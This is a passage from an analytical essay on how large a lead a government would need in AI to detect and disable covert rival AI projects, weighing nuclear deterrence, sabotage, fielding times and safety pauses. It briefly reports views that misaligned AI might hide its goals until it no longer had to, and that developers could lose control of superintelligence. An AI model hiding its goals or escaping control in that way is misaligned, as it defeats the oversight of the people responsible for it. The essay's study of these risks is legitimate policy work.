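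A state might not start a nuclear war over one data center. Deterrence works best at protecting territory and a government's survival, and a limited cyberattack on a secret laboratory directly threatens neither. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly argues that an adversary might expect to keep attacks on American AI projects limited. But the defender's leaders may see the AI project as essential to their survival, and the attacker can't be sure whether they do.

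If the attacker fears a nuclear response, it could in principle try to destroy the rival's arsenal first. That would mean launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons to stop one AI project. Few governments would consider this unless they thought the project might kill everyone.

### Whether AI could undermine a retaliatory force

Some people expect AI to make nuclear weapons much less of an obstacle. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive, "even against nuclear deterrents". *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI might reveal the positions of submarines and mobile missile launchers, or help build defenses against the remaining missiles.

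Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think deterrence will probably survive. An attacker has to find submarines in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. The attacker also has to destroy mobile launchers and missile silos almost simultaneously, with no chance to rehearse. Some command bunkers are 700 meters underground and could withstand a direct nuclear hit. British submarine commanders carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case a nuclear attack destroys the government.

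The requirement to succeed everywhere at once is very demanding. Suppose a country has 100 submarines and launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is

0.99^100 ≈ 37 percent

If the attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of success against each launcher, its chance of success against all of them is about 90 percent. The defender can cheaply lower these odds with decoys, netting over roads or faster launchers, even if its AI is worse than the attacker's.

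Some people think the attacker doesn't need a perfect result. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing view in American policy that there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. A leader who accepts that view and has an AI lead might take risks that others would consider suicidal. Academics mostly reject the view because even a few surviving weapons would be devastating.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that cost has kept a disarming strike out of reach, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, missile defense becomes affordable. Cheap satellites and underwater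 drones could track submarines, and more precise missiles could use smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands.

Pimpale's own figures suggest a tenfold cost reduction would be hard to reach. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at two rocket companies he examines, so total costs would fall only two- to threefold if AI made both free. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut production and launch costs by about 70 to 80 percent. He does expect parts to become much cheaper, since testing and design account for much of their price.

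His argument also requires the defender's costs to stay high. A rival whose AI is six months behind could make the same savings six months later, long before the leader had finished building tens of thousands of interceptors. The rival would also see the satellites going up. A short lead in AI is therefore unlikely to produce this result unless AI speeds up construction as well as design.

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves the attacker's abilities faster than other states can adapt. If it does, an arsenal may be temporarily vulnerable. He worries most about AI that analyzes intelligence the attacker already collects, because the defender might not notice the breakthrough. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the largest weapons change slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031.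 States can deploy decoys much sooner, so slow shipbuilding alone doesn't determine whether they can adapt in time, but a very fast intelligence explosion would leave little time even for decoys.

### Sabotage of the leader

Rivals may try to disable the authorized project first. Its data centers are large and easy to find, which makes it an easier target than the covert project it is meant to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will sabotage any project that seems close to dominating them or losing control of its AI. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The standoff depends on a shared understanding that such a project will not survive, and does not require a treaty.

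Protecting the leader's data centers would be slow and expensive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that building one deep underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction or threaten something else that the leader values. But the difficulty is partly due to the size of the computers, so a small covert project could hide underground much more easily.

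*The Manhattan Trap* argues that anyone who expects superintelligence to be decisive should also expect rivals to attack the project. To be decisive, superintelligence would have to undermine nuclear deterrence and bring a sudden leap in capability, since gradual progress would let rivals keep up or intervene. But rivals who know such a leap is coming have good reason to attack before it happens. Secrecy doesn't solve this, because rivals who can't narrow the lead by stealing the leader's work are more tempted to attack.

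Sabotage has to come early to work. Pimpale argues that once the lead is large enough, the leader will already have trained sufficiently capable AI, and rivals will be too late to stop it. A growing lead therefore limits how long rivals have to act. If the leader needs 18 months to turn a breakthrough into working defenses, they have those 18 months.

Experts disagree about the risk of preventive conflict. Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end of opinion and work by Burdette and colleagues at the low end. They suggest that the United States could lower the risk by credibly promising not to threaten other countries' survival. Such a promise is hard to make credible because a country that becomes dominant may no longer care about the consequences of breaking it. But rivals may doubt that dominance is possible or that it would last, so partial reassurance could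 be enough to prevent an attack.

### From having a capability to using it

Published claims about how quickly governments can use new AI range from weeks to years. Anthropic warns that when a model gains a new ability in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, a government that controls the model can field that ability "in weeks, not years". The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argued in 2026 that a lead of three to six months is "effectively meaningless" for military purposes, because armed forces take years to absorb AI.

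Anthropic's best evidence comes from software, where Firefox's developers, with access to Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. But they control their own code and can publish a repair when they are ready. A military operation needs legal authority, commanders who trust the system, and a connection to older equipment. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programs stall between prototype and trusted use.

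Politics can also cause delays, because a government may lose access to the model that gives its country the lead. Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier model on the American government's classified networks. It then refused to lift restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the tasks are separated:

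| Task | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Using a new AI model to repair software (Firefox) | About a month |
| Fielding some new military AI abilities (Anthropic) | Weeks |
| Absorbing AI across the armed forces (The Cipher Brief) | Years |
| Going from the first atomic test to a mass-produced bomb | 3 years and 8 months |
| Building the first Columbia-class submarine | 11 years |

A cyberattack on a covert project would be closer to the top of this table than a disarming nuclear strike. Rivals took about six and a half months to match Mythos-level AI on complete attacks against better-protected networks. If an agency can field such a model in one month, it has more than five months to find the project and act before its rivals have an equally good model. If fielding takes two years, rivals will have caught up long before the agency is ready. Governments could save time if, before the model exists,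 they train teams and decide who may approve an operation.

### Which lead matters for disabling

Capability thresholds predict the ability to disable a project better than a lead measured in months or effective compute, but the threshold has to match the obstacle. AI that can break into guarded networks is directly useful against a project connected to one, while AI that automates research helps only indirectly, as it does in finding covert projects.

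A lead in months is informative once we subtract the time needed to field the capability. The American nuclear lead was about five months when counted this way, from mass production of the bomb. Effective compute is the least informative measure. A 20-fold advantage could produce a better hacking model or many more copies of it, but we can't infer from it whether either can reach an offline computer.

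These measures are little help in assessing a project that a nuclear state is determined to protect. Unless AI makes a disarming strike feasible, the survival of that state's weapons and its willingness to use them matter more than the size of the AI lead. Even an attacker that knows exactly where such a project is may have to rely on outside pressure or outpace the project instead.

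## Why estimates range from weeks to years

A lead that lets a government break into a rival's data center may be useless if the rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Estimates of the necessary lead therefore depend on what each author wants it to achieve and how fast they expect AI to progress.

Five estimates cover most of the range. Bostrom gave his in *Superintelligence*, and Aschenbrenner gave his in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) derives a range from the Industrial Revolution. The two most recent estimates are from Anthropic's paper on competition with China and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*.

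| Author and date | Size of lead | What the lead is meant to achieve | Assumed speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Weeks in a fast takeoff, perhaps six months in a slower one | World domination | From human-level to far superhuman AI within weeks, or within a year |
| Aschenbrenner (June 2024) | Possibly months, otherwise one to three years | Military dominance, even over nuclear states | A century of military progress in under ten years |
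| Kokotajlo (September 2019) | 0.3 to 3 years | The ability to take over the world | 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution |
| Anthropic (May 2026) | 12 to 24 months | Time to set rules and strengthen defenses | Transformative AI by 2028 |
| AI Futures Project (July 2026) | More than a decade | Time to make AI safe before a hidden project becomes dangerous | Governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 |

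### Why weeks could be enough in a fast takeoff

Bostrom argues that the effect of a lead depends on the speed of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before any other starts, so even a short lead is decisive. If it lasts decades, many projects go through it at the same time and none gets far enough ahead to dominate.

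To see which leads are realistic, he looked at six technologies that the superpowers considered strategically important, and estimated how long the second country took to match the first:

| Technology | Approximate gap |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 months |

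All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom concludes that two projects are very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time. His examples are races between large, well-funded states, so a covert project with few chips could easily be further behind.

A short lead could also be enough in a slower takeoff if progress accelerates along the way. Bostrom expects this to happen after the "crossover", when an AI contributes more to its own improvement than all the people working on it. In one of his illustrations, the AI's capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover and then grows at the rate

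dI/dt = (c + I) × I

where I is the AI's capability and c is the constant contribution from people. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the AI is 1,000 times as capable just under 18 months after the crossover. If a second project follows the same curve a month later, its AI is then only about 25 times as capable as it was at the crossover. A one-month lead has become a 40-fold difference in capability.

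This curve assumes that improvements become easier as AI gets better, whereas economists usually find that new ideas get harder to discover. Bostrom offers it only as an illustration and notes that growth would slow near physical limits.

Bostrom also describes a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three after it. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover, which he thinks would let the leader disable the rival. The rival would reach strong superintelligence three months after its own crossover, so the leader would have six months in total to find the rival and act. An agency that needs a year would be too late, unless superintelligence made its work much faster.

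Imitation could shrink the lead, but a follower may be unable to use the leader's discoveries once the two projects' technology has become too different. Bostrom compares such a follower to a cyclist who has fallen too far back to ride in the leader's slipstream. He adds that an AI system has no disgruntled employees for rivals to bribe, though its human developers could still leak its secrets.

### How decades of military progress could fit into a short lead

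Aschenbrenner begins with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a similar gap of 20 to 30 years would take two to three years to open. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. Kokotajlo's range also comes from dividing years of ordinary progress by a speedup.

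His shorter estimate, of months, requires a rapid intelligence explosion. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expects vastly superhuman AI about a year after AGI. A rival a few months behind might then have roughly human-level AI when the leader's is already much better than any human. He thinks the leader might not have to build a new army, because superhuman hacking could shut down older militaries and small drone swarms could threaten enemy leaders. The estimate therefore depends on the leader being able to use its AI almost immediately. He thinks it's plausible that a lead of months would be decisive, but is more confident that a lead of a couple of years would be.

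One objection is that a much stronger country can still fail to get what it wants. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The technological gap is even larger between modern states and the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, but the islanders have violently resisted every attempt at contact, and nobody has found a morally acceptable way to impose it.

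This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use an AI lead to reshape the world. It matters less for destroying a hidden data center, because the attacker doesn't have to govern anyone afterward. But the attacker could face the same problem if it had to keep inspectors in an unwilling country for years to stop the project from restarting.

### Anthropic's case for 12 to 24 months

Anthropic calls a lead of 12 to 24 months "enormously advantageous" but doesn't claim it would be decisive. It describes a continuing competition in which countries try to build the best models, use them at home, sell them abroad and stay politically stable as AI changes the economy. It rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won.

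Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It argues that Chinese AI companies have stayed within months of American ones partly by smuggling chips, using data centers abroad and distilling American models. It therefore expects the American lead to grow if the United States closes off these routes.

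A new ability that American models gained in 2028 would then reach China in 2029 or 2030. In the meantime, democracies could repair their software, make it harder for Chinese hackers to stay in their networks, and shape international rules for AI. Anthropic also thinks a larger lead would help the United States persuade China to cooperate on safety.

In Anthropic's less favorable scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic calls this neck and neck, although Aschenbrenner thinks a lead that short could decide a war during a rapid intelligence explosion. Anthropic also expects adoption to matter, since China could gain an advantage with slightly weaker models by adopting them sooner. For example, if American models were six months ahead but American agencies took 12 months longer to adopt them, China would have the same ability in use six months earlier.

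Anthropic chose a lead of 12 to 24 months because it thinks better policy could produce one, not because a particular task requires it. Its argument gives good reasons to prefer a longer lead, but it doesn't show whether six months would be too little to stop a covert project or 24 months would be enough.

### Speed, hardware and retaliation

Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI capabilities will improve. In Katja Grace's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the rest of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

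Faster progress makes a lead more valuable but leaves less time to use it. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner can accept very short deadlines because they expect very advanced AI to help the leader act quickly.

Authors also disagree about whether anyone could control such AI. Amadori and colleagues divide expert opinion into three doctrines, and each implies a different answer about the necessary lead:

| Doctrine | What its supporters expect | Lead needed to dominate rivals |
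|---|---|---|
| Dominance | AI research speeds up sharply and the leader controls the result | Possibly very small |
| Extinction | Developers lose control of superintelligence | No lead is enough, because the leader's own AI is the danger |
| Replacement | AI takes over many jobs but doesn't overturn the balance of power | No realistic lead is enough |

Estimates also differ in how much hardware they assume a rival needs. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that AI research required only a personal computer, and he didn't rule out a lone hacker making the final breakthrough. He thought a secret project could pass as ordinary software development. AI 2040 assumes that a dangerous project needs a huge number of chips, so even a project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would take more than ten years, according to *Introducing Plan A*.

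Leaks could shorten that time. Aschenbrenner expected better American algorithms to be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that advantage equals a lead of one to two years, as long as the one Anthropic hopes for. But he also expected China to steal the algorithms unless American companies greatly improved their security. He thinks Chinese companies could use the stolen algorithms because they already know how to train large models and someone could explain the missing ideas in an hour-long call. Others think a thief would lack the practical experience to use them.

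The rival's ability to retaliate can matter more than any of these factors. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough to disable a nuclear arsenal. If he is wrong and enough weapons would survive to retaliate, even a much longer lead might not make it acceptable to attack a nuclear state's project.

### The timing condition with three sets of assumptions

The time a leader needs to find a project, field a capability and carry out an operation can also vary from weeks to years. The three cases below use invented numbers to show how much this matters:

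| Case | Find the project | Field the capability | Act | Required lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 week | 2 weeks | 1 week | About 1 month |
| Middle | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1 year |
| Slow | 12 months | 24 months | 6 months | 3½ years |

In the fast case, an agency might already suspect a particular building and have a trained team waiting for a better hacking model. In the middle case, investigators have useful evidence, but officials still need to test the model and approve its use. The slow case is more like searching for a well-hidden state project and then developing new military equipment.

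To see which step matters most, we can start from the middle case and replace one number at a time with its value from the fast or slow case:

| Step changed | Required lead with the fast value | Required lead with the slow value |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 9 months | 21 months |
| Fielding | 6½ months | 30 months |
| Acting | 9 months | 15 months |

Fielding has the largest effect, with a difference of almost two years between its fast and slow values. This is partly because its range is the widest. But a government with a trained team and no idea where to look would gain more from a faster search than from faster fielding.

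The required lead also falls if the agency searches and prepares at the same time, from 12 to 9 months in the middle case and from 42 to 30 months in the slow case. A faster search wouldn't shorten the lead further in either case, because the agency would still be preparing when investigators found the project.

Five of the six gaps in Bostrom's table were longer than one month, three were longer than a year, and two longer than three and a half years. If leads over covert projects were similar, a government would often have enough time in the fast case but not in the slow one.

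The rival's speed can matter as much as the leader's. Suppose a covert project needs 18 months of work at its current pace to become dangerous. In the middle case, the leader needs 12 months and finishes with six to spare. If the project doubles its speed, it becomes dangerous after nine months, and the leader is three months late.

A longer operation also gives spies more time to steal the leader's model. If the chance of theft is 3 percent each month, the leader has a 97 percent chance of avoiding it throughout the fast case, 69 percent in the middle case and 28 percent in the slow case.

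### Hesitation and time spent on safety

A leader might not use its advantage as soon as it can. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage during its nuclear monopoly. But in 1946 it offered to give up the monopoly under the Baruch plan, which would have put uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union's opponents could easily outvote it.

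Bostrom gives several reasons why people might hold back. A state will rarely risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of becoming ten times larger. Members of a group that seizes power also have to worry that a faction within it will then turn on the rest. He expects leaders to hesitate less if technology lets them disarm a rival without killing anyone.

Making AI safe also takes time. Aschenbrenner thinks a leader might have to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to be sure it can control its systems. A leader with a two-year head start would still be 18 months ahead afterward, but he expects that one with only a two-month lead would rush ahead without adequate safety work, because rivals would overtake it during the pause.

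If the six-month pause delays the leader by the full six months, the required lead rises from one month to seven in the fast case and from 42 months to 48 in the slow case. Waiting six months for better intelligence or permission to attack would have the same effect. Delay therefore increases the required lead by a larger proportion when that lead is short.

A leader could also keep working but use some of its chips for safety research. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast. If that relationship holds, a project with half its chips works about 62 percent as fast. After a year, it would have done just over seven months of work and lost almost five months of its lead.

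In the interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says the safety work will probably take more than a year, and even a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone. Misaligned AI might hide its goals until it no longer had to, so developers couldn't rely on spotting each problem and fixing it. They might have to stop several times and repeat training runs, and safer training methods could be slower. He thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at 100 times human speed might finish in a few years. These are personal judgments, since nobody has aligned a superintelligence.

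If he is right that safety work takes at least a year, it would use up half or all of the lead Anthropic hopes for. A government with a 24-month lead would have 12 months left, just enough for the middle case. With a 12-month lead, it would have no time left to deal with a covert project. AI 2040 also depends on a hidden project staying behind for so long because the authorized projects spend most of the 2030s making AI safe before they build superintelligence.

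A pause can add less than its full length to the required lead if the rival depends on the leader. Suppose half of a covert project's progress comes from copying the authorized projects. If those projects pause for six months, the covert project advances by only about three. Investigators can also keep searching during the pause. In the middle case, they would find the project before the pause ended, so six months of extra safety work would raise the required lead from 12 months to 15 instead of 18.

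Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that skipping safety work to gain a longer lead is not worth it for governments, because rivals catch up within months. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese AI from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. A percentage gap is weak evidence of how many months a lead will last, but Moonshot matched Mythos-level hacking in six and a half months, which supports his point. A government that permanently weakened its safety rules could remain less safe after its lead had ended.

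### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts that governments and AI companies could investigate now. Companies could limit the number of chips AI researchers can use and measure how much this slows them down. Agencies could time how long a team takes to prepare a new model and use it against a realistic copy of a guarded network. Governments could hide test clusters and see whether inspectors find them.

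Barnett and Scher propose research on how long different countries would need to make AI chips, build a data center or reach a particular level of capability. They also want to know which kinds of sabotage would work and which might start a larger conflict. In *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), a member of the AI Futures Project reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain, but think further work could significantly improve the analysis.

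Other facts may become clear only when it is too late to plan around them. Planners can't be confident from an exercise that a first strike would destroy every nuclear weapon. Developers may not be able to learn from small experiments how long it takes to align an AI much smarter than they are, especially if the AI can hide its failures.

The estimates measure different things, so better evidence would not make them all agree. Bostrom, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo ask how far ahead someone must be to dominate the world or defeat a major power. Anthropic asks how large a lead the United States could gain through better policy. AI 2040's figure is the time a hidden project with few chips would need to become decisive. All of them could be right. A six-month lead might be decisive during an intelligence explosion, even if the United States could get 24 months ahead of China before one began and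 a small covert project would need more than a decade to become decisive.

Governments also differ in how much risk they will accept. In the example with four independent signals, investigators still have a 7 percent chance of missing a covert project after ten years. One government might accept that risk and plan around a ten-year lead, while another would want a longer one.
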